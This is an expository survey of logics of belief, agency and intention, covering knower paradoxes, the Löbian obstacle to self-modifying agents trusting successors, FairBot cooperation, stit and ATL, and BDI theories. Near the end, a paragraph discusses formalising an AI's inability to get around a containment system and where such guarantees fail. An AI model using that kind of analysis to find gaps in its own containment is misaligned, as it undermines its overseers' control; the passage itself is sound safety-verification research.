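Belief can be written as an operator, which attaches to a sentence, so that Bp contains p itself, or as a predicate, which attaches to the sentence's name, as in Bel('p'). An agent can use names to generalise about sentences. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives the example of an agent that wants to represent that it has a false belief, that is, that there is some x such that it believes x and x is not true. With only an operator, the agent can represent that it falsely believes p, but not that one of its beliefs is false when it doesn't know which. It also cannot represent "a believes everything that b has reported".

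The drawback of using a predicate is that the fixed-point lemma applies to it in a language with arithmetic. Richard Montague proved in 1963 that axiom T and necessitation are then inconsistent for knowledge. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) explains that the proof uses a sentence δ that is equivalent to "the agent does not know δ". If the agent knew δ, then δ would be true by T, and so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know δ. Since δ is equivalent to this conclusion, we have proved δ, and by necessitation the agent knows δ, which is a contradiction. The proof does not require axiom K or axiom 4.

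Richmond Thomason proved a similar result for belief in 1980, without assuming that beliefs are true. He considered an agent that believes all logical truths and whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it holds each of its beliefs, and believes Bφ → φ for each φ. If such an agent also believes some basic axioms of arithmetic, it believes everything. KD45 imposes all of these conditions except the belief in arithmetic, so the same clash arises when a predicate expresses belief.

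Many logicians took these results as a reason to use operators. Grim (1993) quotes Montague's view that treating necessity as a predicate would mean giving up virtually all of modal logic, but disputes that operators avoid the paradox. Perlis shows that operators are safe only in a limited language, since a modal logic becomes just as vulnerable when its language can describe the result of substituting one expression for another. He thinks any commonsense reasoner needs this ability, for example to understand the remark "if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr. Smith', I would have known who you meant". In *A new modal liar*, Parent (2016) argues that an operator can produce a liar-like paradox even without necessitation.

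Gorbow keeps a single knowledge predicate that applies to every sentence, but adds a separate predicate for truth. The axiom "every sentence the agent knows is true" replaces "if the agent knows φ, then φ". The system is consistent, and it proves φ exactly when it proves that φ is true. However, it can't always prove the conditional "if φ is true, then φ", so an agent that merely supposes φ to be true may be unable to reason from φ.

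### Trusting a successor

Suppose that robot a acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a replacement, robot c, which will follow the same rule and use the same formal system. Robot c will be faster, so robot a can't predict what c will do. It knows only that c will have proved each action safe before taking it. To conclude that these actions will be safe, robot a needs to prove "if the system proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action c might take. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions it can already prove safe, and checking them all in advance would defeat the purpose of building a faster robot.

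Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They used the word "tiling" for agents that approve the construction of similar agents, because the pattern repeats.

One response is to make robot a's system stronger than c's by adding the axiom that whatever c's system proves is true. Robot a can then trust c, but c can trust only a successor whose system is weaker than its own. If the designer starts with a finite stack of systems, the line of trusted successors eventually ends.

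Attempts to let trust continue indefinitely can also lead an agent to put off an important task forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe this procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose that someone must eventually press a button, and that each day's agent may leave the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that a later one will. Because today's agent trusts such proofs, it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons in the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

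### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can also be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is safe but fragile. As Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two simulators would simulate each other forever.

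Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than both defecting for lack of a proof. To see why, let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and write □C for "Peano arithmetic proves C". The definition of FairBot implies □C → C, and Peano arithmetic can prove this. It therefore proves C, by Löb's theorem, and both programs find the proof.

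The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A mean that the first cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. Then □A → B and □B → A. A proof of A ∧ B gives a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem gives A ∧ B, so both cooperate. This result depends on the programs searching for proofs of cooperation. If each instead searched for a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated unless it found one, the same reasoning would make both defect.

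If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this to show that a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by submitting a different program.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. This second proof uses a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The stronger system is needed because FairBot defects against a program that always defects only because Peano arithmetic does not prove that the program cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that it lacks such a proof. PrudentBot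 cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

No program is best against every opponent, since someone can write an opponent that punishes any given feature of the program's code. Barasz and colleagues also call the setting notably artificial, because it assumes perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly very long computations.

### Ways out, and what they cost

The simplest solution is to give up D as a rule the agent can use. The agent then reasons in provability logic, which has Löb's formula as an axiom. This logic is enough for FairBot, but a robot that uses it cannot assume that its own reasoning is consistent when it plans.

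Ahrenbach keeps axiom D and drops axioms 4 and 5 for belief, which stops the derivation of Löb's theorem at line 6. The drawback is that the agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. Ahrenbach's logics also keep T and necessitation for knowledge. Montague's sentence δ makes these two inconsistent even without axiom 4, so the repair works for belief but not for knowledge.

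Another approach is to divide belief into levels. A level-0 belief does not mention belief, a level-1 belief can mention only level-0 beliefs, and so on, so no sentence can refer to itself. The agent then can't make a statement about all its beliefs at once. Proof systems allow something similar. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that any finite set of its own axioms is consistent. But a successor limited to such a set would again be weaker than the agent that built it.

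An agent's beliefs about its own beliefs can also be wrong because its beliefs change over time. In Perlis's example, an agent with exactly two beliefs comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs", which is false because the agent now has three. An agent that only describes the beliefs it held a moment ago avoids this problem, but its description may already be out of date.

An agent that uses probabilities can be slightly uncertain about its own beliefs. Consider the sentence "b's probability for this sentence is below 1/2". If robot b knew its own probabilities exactly, it would be certain that the sentence was true or certain that it was false, and either would contradict the probability it had assigned. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that an agent can consistently know its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. Robot b can then give the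 sentence a probability of 1/2 without being sure which side of 1/2 its probability is on. The proof does not provide a program that computes such probabilities.

According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

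A limit on the length of proofs also restores some self-trust. For any φ and limit n, b can go through every possible proof of up to n symbols. If one of them proves φ, then b can prove φ. If none does, b can prove that none does. Either way, b can prove "if I have a proof of φ with at most n symbols, then φ", even when it can't prove φ. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with n, so writing out this search takes far more than n symbols. An agent limited to n symbols can't use this method, and Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The same result lets FairBots with limited time cooperate, provided that they search far enough. If the limit is too low, neither finds a proof and both defect.

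## Stating what an agent does and can do

An event model describes what may happen and who notices, but not who brought an event about or what else that agent could have done. Three kinds of logic cover what event models leave out. Dynamic logic formalises sentences such as "if a moves the crate, bay 1 will be empty", which give the effect of a named action. Stit logic formalises "a sees to it that bay 1 is empty", which attributes a result to an agent's choice without naming the action. Coalition logic and alternating-time logic formalise "a can make sure that bay 1 is empty, whatever b does", which may be true even if a never touches the crate.

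### Named actions and their effects

Dynamic logic has operators [α] and ⟨α⟩ for each action α. In its models, arrows for α lead from each state to every state in which executing α could end. [α]φ is true at a state if φ is true at every state its α-arrows lead to, and ⟨α⟩φ is true if φ is true at at least one of them. The truth condition for [α] has the same form as the one for belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Tony Hoare's 1969 method for proving programs correct. Hoare wrote {P} S {Q} for "if P holds before program S runs, Q holds when it finishes". In dynamic logic this is P → [S]Q.

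Actions combine the way programs do. The action α;β is α followed by β, α ∪ β is either one, α∗ is α repeated any finite number of times, and φ? continues only if φ is true. In Herzig and colleagues' example of felling a tree, d means "the tree is down" and the program is (¬d?; chop)∗; d?, or "chop while the tree stands, and stop when it is down".

The main axiom for repetition is a form of induction: [α∗](φ → [α]φ) → (φ → [α∗]φ). If φ is true now and no step makes it false, φ stays true after any number of steps. A designer can use this to prove that a robot never leaves its lane by showing that no single step takes it outside the lane.

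The formula [α]φ is trivially true when α cannot be executed. If b's arm is broken, "after b lifts the crate, the crate is on the truck" is true, and so is "after b lifts the crate, the crate is not on the truck". Similarly, "after the tree-felling program runs, the tree is down" is true even if the tree never falls, because the program then never finishes and so has no final state. The designer therefore has to prove separately that the action can be carried out and that the program stops.

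The modeller must also specify what an action leaves unchanged. The formula p → [move]¬p gives the effect of moving the crate but does not specify whether the door is still shut afterwards. With 20 actions and 50 atoms, there are 1,000 such questions, and the answer to most is "no change". This is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Raymond Reiter's solution needs only one main axiom for each fact that can change. In the Encyclopedia's example, a vase is broken after an action if and only if either the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. This works only if the modeller has thought of every action that could break or mend the vase. Event models use the same solution.

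Dynamic logic is the natural choice for a program whose commands the modeller can list. But its standard version can only express what would or could happen if an agent acted, not that the agent does act.

### Results guaranteed by a choice

Stit logic does describe what an agent actually does. Its models have four ingredients:

- Moments form a tree, so each moment has one past but may have many possible futures.
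- A history is a complete path through the tree, that is, one full course of events.
- At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories passing through it into separate sets, called cells. By choosing, the agent restricts the future to one cell, but other agents and chance determine which history in the cell comes about.
- The agents are independent: if we pick one cell for each agent at a moment, the cells always have at least one history in common. No agent's choice can make another's impossible.

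Since the future is open, whether a formula is true depends on both the moment and the history. □φ, read "it is settled that φ", is true at a moment if φ is true on every history through that moment, and ◇φ is true if φ is true on at least one. The Chellas operator, cstit_a φ, is true on a history h if φ is true on every history in a's cell that contains h. The deliberative operator, dstit_a φ, also requires φ to be false on some history through the moment outside that cell, so that a's choice makes a difference.

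Suppose that a door opens only if robots a and b press their buttons at the same moment. Let o mean "the door opens".

| History | Robot a | Robot b | Door | Who sees to this result alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | presses | presses | opens | neither |
| h2 | presses | does not press | stays shut | b |
| h3 | does not press | presses | stays shut | a |
| h4 | does not press | does not press | stays shut | a, and also b |

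Robot a's cells are {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, and robot b's are {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. The door opens on h1 but stays shut on h2 and h3. On h1, a does not see to it that the door opens, because a's cell also contains h2. Neither does b, because b's cell also contains h3. A group's cell consists of the histories that its members' cells share. On h1, the pair's cell is {h1}, so a and b together see to it that the door opens.

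On h3, robot a's cell is {h3, h4}. The door stays shut on both of these histories but opens on h1, so dstit_a ¬o is true. On h4, each robot by itself guarantees that the door stays shut, which complicates assigning responsibility later.

The two operators give the same result for the door because its state isn't settled in advance. They differ on settled matters, where only the Chellas operator makes it true that a sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. Each can define the other, since dstit_a φ is equivalent to cstit_a φ ∧ ¬□φ, and cstit_a φ to dstit_a φ ∨ □φ. Being in the same cell is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so cstit_a obeys S5, which makes it easier to calculate with. The deliberative operator is closer to ordinary speech but less regular. For example, a can see to it that both the door stays shut and 2 + 2 = 4 without seeing to it that 2 + 2 = 4.

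Stit can also express refraining, as dstit_a ¬dstit_a φ. By pressing its button, a refrains from keeping the door shut, although whether the door opens is up to b. Refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing.

Once the door is open, that fact is settled, so a modeller can no longer use the deliberative operator to attribute it to an agent. To say who opened the door, the modeller can use Belnap and Perloff's original operator, the achievement stit. An achievement stit statement is true if an earlier choice by the agent guaranteed the present result, and the result could have been otherwise at this same instant if the agent had chosen differently.

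Independence implies that if an agent a sees to it that another agent b sees to it that φ, then φ was settled anyway. Suppose that a does this on history h, and take any other history h′ through the same moment. By independence, a's cell containing h and b's cell containing h′ share some history h″. Since h″ is in a's cell, b sees to it that φ on h″. Since h′ and h″ are in the same cell of b's, φ is true on h′ too. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) uses this result to define "it is settled that φ" as an abbreviation of cstit_a cstit_b φ when there are two or more agents.

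So a cannot make b press the button. In stit, one agent can remove another's alternatives but cannot guarantee how the other will use a free choice. This holds even if a gives an order at one moment and b responds at the next. If the order guarantees that b will press, then b's pressing is already settled when b's turn comes, and b does not deliberatively see to it.

### What a group has a strategy to achieve

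A designer often wants to know what agents could bring about, regardless of what they actually do. The designer can state this for a single step in Marc Pauly's coalition logic, and for any number of steps in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997.

Both can use models called concurrent game structures. In each state, every agent has a set of available actions, and the actions that all agents take at once determine the next state. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ means that the members of group C have a joint action that makes φ true in the next state, whatever the other agents do. ATL also has ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ, "C can keep φ true forever", and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ), "C can bring about ψ and keep φ true until then". These two formulas require strategies, which prescribe an action for each state or for each sequence of states so far.

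For the door, ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩Xo and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X¬o are true, while ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xo is false. Herzig and Schwarzentruber point out in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* (2008) that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ amounts to the stit formula "possibly, C sees to it that φ is true next". ATL combines "possibly" and "sees to it that" in one operator, so it cannot express that C is exercising its ability now.

Unlike beliefs, abilities can't always be combined. An agent that can switch a lamp on and can switch it off cannot do both at once. Saying that a group can do something assumes that its members agree on a strategy. If two robots must choose the same bay to meet, ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X(they meet) is true, but without an agreement one may go to bay 1 and the other to bay 2.

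In *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, Bulling, Dix and Jamroga describe two robots pushing a carriage from opposite sides around a loop with positions 0, 1 and 2. If one robot pushes and the other waits, the carriage moves one place; otherwise it stays put. From position 0, robot 1 cannot make sure that the carriage reaches position 1, because robot 2 can cancel each push by pushing back. But robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever by waiting when the carriage is at 0 and pushing when it is at 2.

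A program can find this strategy by elimination. It starts with the states where the goal holds, here 0 and 2, and deletes any state from which robot 1 cannot force the system into a remaining state. It repeats this until nothing changes. Here it deletes nothing, so robot 1 can succeed from either state.

### Knowing that one can and knowing how

That strategy requires robot 1 to tell position 0 from position 2. If it sees only the colour of the floor, which is the same at both, it must do the same thing in both places. If it waits, robot 2 may push the carriage from 2 to 1, and if it pushes, the carriage may go from 0 to 1.

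Robot b has one attempt at a three-digit lock and no information about the code. There are 1,000 possible situations, one for each code, and in each there is an action that opens the lock. So b knows that some action available to it would work. But no single action works in all 1,000 situations, and b cannot tell them apart, so it does not know how to open the lock. The order of the phrases matters, because "in every situation there is an action that works" is weaker than "there is an action that works in every situation". Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point with two face-down cards, an ace that wins and a joker that loses.

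A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. "Enter 472" is uniform, but "Enter the correct code" is not, because it prescribes 1,000 different actions in situations that b cannot tell apart.

An agent can have a uniform strategy that succeeds without knowing how to succeed. If the code happens to be 472, "enter 472" opens the lock. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, define ability by success from the actual state, so under their definition b can open the lock whatever the code is. Bulling and colleagues require the same uniform strategy to succeed from every state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, so under their definition b cannot open the lock, which is the answer a designer would want.

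Memory can give b the missing ability. If b may try as often as it likes and remembers how many attempts it has made, it can enter 000, then 001, and so on, and is sure to succeed within 1,000 attempts. This strategy is uniform because b can tell a history with three attempts from one with four. Without memory, and with nothing on the lock to show what it has tried, b can't tell one attempt from the next and must enter the same code every time.

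These definitions treat indistinguishability between states as an equivalence relation, as in S5, so they cannot represent a mistaken agent. Suppose the code was 472 and someone changed it while b was away. Entering 472 works in every world that b considers possible, but it fails in the actual one. For such an agent, the modeller should use the belief arrows to work out which strategy the agent would trust, then check whether that strategy succeeds from the actual state.

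### What the logics cost to use

The cost depends on what the modeller wants to ask. To find out whether a specification is consistent, one asks whether a formula is satisfiable. Herzig and Schwarzentruber give these results, with the stit logics taken without temporal operators:

| Logic | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| Stit with one agent | NP-complete |
| Stit with two or more agents, without groups | NEXPTIME-complete |
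| Stit with groups, three or more agents | undecidable |
| Coalition logic | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL∗, which mixes temporal operators freely | 2EXPTIME-complete |

For NP-complete problems, a program can check a proposed solution quickly but may need exponential time to find one. NEXPTIME-complete problems are harder, since even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

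Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove that group stit is undecidable by treating the agents' choices as coordinates. With agents a, b and c, each combination of choices is a point in a three-dimensional grid. "b and c together see to it that φ" means that φ stays true whatever a does, so it holds at every point on a line in a's direction. Operators for all three directions give a known modal logic of three-dimensional grids, whose satisfiability problem is undecidable. No finite list of axioms and standard rules captures group stit for three or more agents.

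A modeller can avoid this problem in several ways. If the groups mentioned are nested, such as {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, satisfiability is only NP-complete. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) limits how many actions each agent has, and translates the resulting version of group stit into a logic where every satisfiable formula has a finite model. A modeller who already has a finite model, like the one with four histories, can just evaluate formulas in it.

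Model checking means evaluating a formula in a given model. For ATL with perfect information, where every agent always knows the current state, it takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. This can still be slow with many agents, since 20 robots with two actions each have 1,048,576 joint actions in every state.

If agents have imperfect information and no memory, a program can try every uniform strategy, because the number of strategies is finite, though it may be very large. Dima and Ţiplea proved that model checking is undecidable when agents have imperfect information and perfect memory. For any Turing machine, their proof builds a game with three agents, two of them working as a team, in which the team can avoid an error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. The third agent decides which cell of the machine's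 tape the play follows. One team member cannot distinguish a cell from the gap beside it, and the other cannot distinguish that gap from the next cell. Each must act the same way in situations it cannot distinguish, so information about the machine's head passes from cell to cell, and the team has to simulate the machine correctly to avoid the error state.

The proof depends on team members who each see something the other misses. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) identifies decidable cases in which observation is hierarchical, meaning that the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. A designer can also limit memory, since real robots have finite memories, and check every strategy that fits in a memory of a given size. A failed search leaves open whether a larger memory would have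 been enough.

### Objections and replies

A common complaint about stit is that it doesn't specify which action the agent took. "The robot sees to it that it is through the door" is true whether the robot turns the handle or rams the door. Anyone concerned about damage to the door needs to distinguish the two.

Leaving out the action also makes it hard to express knowing how. At each of the 1,000 moments where b might be facing the lock, "enter 472" is a different set of histories, and an ordinary stit model doesn't mark these sets as the same action. Herzig and colleagues mention several attempts to add names for choices, including John Horty and Eric Pacuit's 2017 work on action types. A type is a kind of action that an agent can perform at different moments. Once the cells have types, a uniform strategy prescribes the same type at all moments the agent cannot tell apart.

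In *A dynamic logic of agency I*, Herzig and Lorini take the named actions of dynamic logic and the "settled" operator as basic, and reconstruct stit from them. A modeller can then write that there is a possible history on which agent *a* rams the door and afterwards is through, and can also say whether *a* does so on the actual history.

*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) bases stit on models that computer scientists already use for programs. Each world is a numbered sequence of stages, and each stage specifies which action each agent performs. An agent's possible actions are those it performs in worlds with the same past. This makes the choices less mysterious, since a programmer could read them off from runs of a system, but the formulas still cannot name an action. Rong and Ding give a complete set of axioms for this logic,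 which also covers time and obligation, and show that it is decidable. It has operators for single agents and for all agents together, but not for the groups in between, which cause the undecidability with three agents.

Others object that independence is too strong. In an example from Herzig and colleagues, two agents stand in front of a door too narrow for both to go through at once. Each can go through if the other does nothing. If "go through" is a choice, independence fails. The usual reply is that agents choose what to try. Both can try to go through, and if they do, they get stuck. But then neither agent can see to it that it gets through, even when the other doesn't intend to move, because the other could still try.

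A modeller who finds stit's independence assumption too strict can use the logic of "bringing it about that", an older, related logic that does not require independence. It allows one agent to make another do something, but fewer inferences are valid in it. For instance, an agent may bring about φ ∧ ψ without bringing about φ.

The hardest objection is that these logics fail to separate ability from luck. The philosopher Anthony Kenny observed that an expert darts player is able to hit the bullseye and a beginner is not, even if the beginner hits it once. In dynamic logic, ⟨throw⟩bullseye is true of both, because both might hit it. Stit and ATL require a guaranteed result, which rules out the beginner but also an expert who misses one throw in a hundred. Kenny thought that someone with an ability usually succeeds when they try under normal conditions. Herzig and colleagues say that nobody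 has yet formalised this satisfactorily. An obvious step for a robot would be to require some minimum probability of success, but the designer would still have to say which conditions count as normal.

Luck matters just as much when a designer wants to show that an agent cannot do something. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) adds an operator to coalition logic for "C is unable to ensure φ". The operator abbreviates ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ, so it adds no expressive power, but it makes some easily confused principles explicit. If a group is unable to ensure φ, so is every smaller group within it. The converse fails, since neither robot can open the door alone but together they can. One agent's inability to ensure a result also doesn't give its opponent the power to prevent it. If the two robots choose bays at the same time, robot a cannot ensure that they meet, and robot b cannot ensure that they don't.

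Wang treats safety guarantees as claims about inability, such as that an AI is unable to get around a containment system. The operator is too weak for this purpose in one way, because an agent that is unable to ensure its escape may still escape if someone else makes a mistake. To rule this out, the designer has to show that all the agents together are unable to bring about an escape, which Wang proves is equivalent to no escape happening whatever anyone does. The operator is also too demanding, because Wang's logic assumes perfect information, so a robot that doesn't know the code to a lock still counts as able to open it. Requiring uniform strategies corrects this, but the robot then counts as unable to open the lock even though it has one chance in a thousand of guessing the code.

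## Stating what an agent intends

Stit and ATL describe what robot b does and what it could ensure, but not what it is trying to do. Suppose b is driving towards bay 2 with a crate. It may be delivering the crate or heading for a charger beside the bay. Its movements so far are the same either way, but if someone seals the bay, only a robot that was delivering has a reason to change course. BDI logics represent this difference by modelling agents' intentions as well as their beliefs and desires.

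### Bratman's case for a third attitude

Bratman argued that no combination of beliefs and desires amounts to an intention. As *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) describes his theory, an agent with limited time cannot work out the best action afresh at every moment, so it decides some things in advance and relies on those decisions later. An intention differs from a desire in that it controls what the agent does rather than just influencing it.

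Suppose robot b has to store a crate, and bays 2 and 3 would do equally well. Once b forms the intention to use bay 2, it stops comparing the bays, although it still desires neither more than the other, and turns to the next question, such as which route to take. The intention also filters b's options: b now rules out a job at the far end of the warehouse until it has stored the crate. (Bratman allows an exception where adopting the new option would itself change the belief that makes it conflict with the existing intention.) The intention also persists, so b does not reconsider each time it passes bay 3. It gives up the intention only if it has stored the crate, believes that it can't, or has abandoned some larger intention that storing the crate was meant to serve.

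We can't keep to two attitudes by treating b's intention as a new belief that it will go to bay 2, because b could have that belief without the intention. If b were sitting on a conveyor belt that ends at bay 2, it would expect to arrive there but would have no reason to plan a route.

### Cohen and Levesque's definitions

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in terms of other attitudes. Each world is a timeline with one past and one future, so an agent that is unsure what will happen considers several worlds possible. Belief obeys KD45. Pref_b φ means that agent b prefers φ, and the arrows for Pref_b lead only to worlds that b considers possible. This condition, called realism, prevents b from preferring what it believes will not happen.

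Write Fφ for "φ is true now or later" and Gφ for "φ is true from now on". Meyer and colleagues give the definitions in a slightly simplified form:

| Attitude | Definition |
|---|---|
| Achievement goal | AGoal_b φ: Pref_b Fφ ∧ B_b ¬φ |
| Persistent goal | PGoal_b φ: AGoal_b φ ∧ (AGoal_b φ U (B_b φ ∨ B_b G¬φ)) |
| Intention | Intend_b φ: PGoal_b φ ∧ B_b F(b does something after which φ is true) |

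Delivering the crate to bay 2 is an achievement goal for agent b if b prefers that it will deliver the crate and believes that it hasn't done so yet. The goal is persistent if b keeps it until b believes either that it has delivered the crate or that it never will. A persistent goal is an intention if b also believes that it will do something that ends with the crate delivered.

The original definition of a persistent goal includes a third condition under which the agent can drop the goal, which the modeller specifies. Meyer and colleagues explain it with a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the wall. Another student then opens the door. The first student has neither climbed the wall nor found it impossible to climb, but no longer has any reason to climb it.

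The original definition of intention is also stricter about how the agent achieves the result. According to *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007), it requires the agent to have done the action immediately after believing that it was about to do it. This requirement handles a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which a man sets out to kill his uncle, gets so agitated on the way that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The man killed his uncle but did not carry out his intention to do so.

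Neither version requires the agent's action to make any difference. Suppose that before dawn b believes the sun is not up but will rise. By realism, b also prefers that it will rise, and keeps this preference until it believes the sun is up. If b expects to be driving at dawn, it believes it will do something after which the sun is up, so by the simplified definition b intends the sunrise. Deliberative stit excludes such cases by requiring that the result could have been otherwise.

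### Rao and Georgeff's three relations

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, follow Bratman more closely and make intention a basic operator. Each of their worlds is a tree of possible futures, as in a stit model. "Inevitable φ" means that φ is true on every path, like stit's □φ, and "optional φ" means that φ is true on at least one, like ◇φ. They use several worlds to represent what b doesn't know and the branches within each world to represent what b can choose.

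An agent has three sets of arrows, for belief, goals and intentions, and it intends whatever is true in all the worlds its intention arrows lead to. Belief obeys KD45, and the other two operators obey K and D. The condition that links them, strong realism, has two parts:

- For every belief world, some goal world is a sub-tree of it.
- For every goal world, some intention world is a sub-tree of it.

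Suppose b has only one belief world, with branches for driving to bay 2, driving to bay 3 and staying put. Pruning the staying-put branch gives a goal world, and pruning the bay 3 branch as well gives an intention world. Delivery to bay 2 is inevitable in the intention world, so b intends it. The bay 2 branch is also in the belief world, so b believes that this delivery is possible, though it need not believe that it will happen.

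Two further axioms concern action. The first requires b to attempt any basic action it intends to do next, though the attempt may fail. The logic distinguishes a failed attempt from no attempt. Meyer and colleagues find this axiom rather strict, because an agent might reasonably postpone the action. The second requires b to give up every intention eventually, so it cannot postpone acting forever.

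Branching time also solves a puzzle that Drew McDermott published in 1982. An agent intends to rescue Little Nell, who is in mortal danger. It is confident of success, so it concludes that she will be safe, sees nothing left to do and drops the intention. If time is modelled as a tree, the agent believes only that she is safe on some path, and that belief gives it no reason to drop the intention.

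### A delivery that drains the battery

Suppose b intends to deliver the crate and believes that doing so will leave its battery flat. It would be odd to say that b intends a flat battery. If someone recharged b on the way, b would not try to run the battery down again. A logic has a side-effect problem if it implies that agents intend everything they believe will accompany what they intend.

Let f mean "b's battery is flat". Robot b believes G(d → f), so d → f is always true in every world it considers possible. Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, all of b's preferred worlds are among these. Since b prefers Fd, it also prefers Ff. It believes the battery is not flat yet, so a flat battery is one of its achievement goals.

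Cohen and Levesque block the last step, from goal to intention, by requiring that the goal persist over time. Suppose that halfway there b learns of a charging strip in the floor and stops believing that delivery will drain its battery. It then no longer prefers Ff, although it believes neither that the battery is flat nor that it never will be. The goal was therefore not persistent, and b never intended the drain. But if b keeps its belief until it has delivered the crate, the goal persists and b does intend the drain. Whether b intends the drain at the start thus depends on whether it later stops believing that delivery will cause it. Creel and colleagues, who keep this solution in their own theory, admit that it works "for the wrong reasons".

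Under strong realism, b can intend to deliver the crate without intending to drain its battery, even if it never stops believing that the delivery will do so. Every belief world needs a goal world inside it, but there can also be goal worlds that are not inside any belief world. The modeller can add a goal world in which b delivers the crate and the battery stays charged, with a matching intention world. Robot b then delivers the crate in all its intention worlds, but its battery is flat in only some of them, so it does not intend the drain. It can still use its belief in planning, for example to book a charger.

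| Condition | Where b's goal arrows lead | Must b have the drain as a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | only to worlds b considers possible | yes |
| Strong realism (Rao and Georgeff) | to a sub-tree of each world b considers possible, and perhaps to other worlds | no |
| Weak realism (David Sadek) | to at least one world b considers possible | no |

The drawback is that strong realism allows b not to intend the drain but does not guarantee it. If the modeller leaves out the extra world, b still intends the drain. So the modeller has to decide which side effects are unintended and add worlds for them that b believes to be impossible. Meyer and colleagues mention a logic that guarantees the right answer by giving up preference arrows. In that logic, however, an agent can prefer to deliver the crate and return to base without preferring to deliver the crate.

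Logical omniscience is a problem for intention as well as belief, and none of the arrow-based logics helps with it. By the K axiom and the necessitation rule, Rao and Georgeff's agents intend every logical truth and everything that follows logically from their intentions.

Bratman's asymmetry thesis holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will. Rao and Georgeff concede in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* that their first logic solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis. Strong realism rules out intending what an agent believes to be impossible, which is less than Bratman wanted.

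### Three robots at a sealed bay

Rao and Georgeff add a commitment strategy as a separate axiom, so a modeller can combine the same logic with different kinds of agent. Each axiom states that if b intends φ to come about, it keeps this intention until a stopping condition is true:

| Commitment | Stopping condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | B_b φ | b believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | B_b φ ∨ ¬B_b (optional Fφ) | or b no longer believes success is possible |
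| Open-minded | B_b φ ∨ ¬Goal_b (optional Fφ) | or success is no longer one of b's goals |

Suppose b sets out to deliver the crate to bay 2. On the way it hears that the customer has cancelled the order, and when it arrives it finds that someone has permanently sealed the bay. An open-minded b can drop the goal, and the intention with it, when it hears of the cancellation, so it turns back early. A single-minded b has to keep going because delivery still looks possible, and it stops when it sees the seal. A blindly committed b keeps trying to deliver the crate even after it sees the seal.

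Without the cancellation, an open-minded b would also reach the bay and stop there. Under strong realism, b cannot have a goal that it believes to be impossible.

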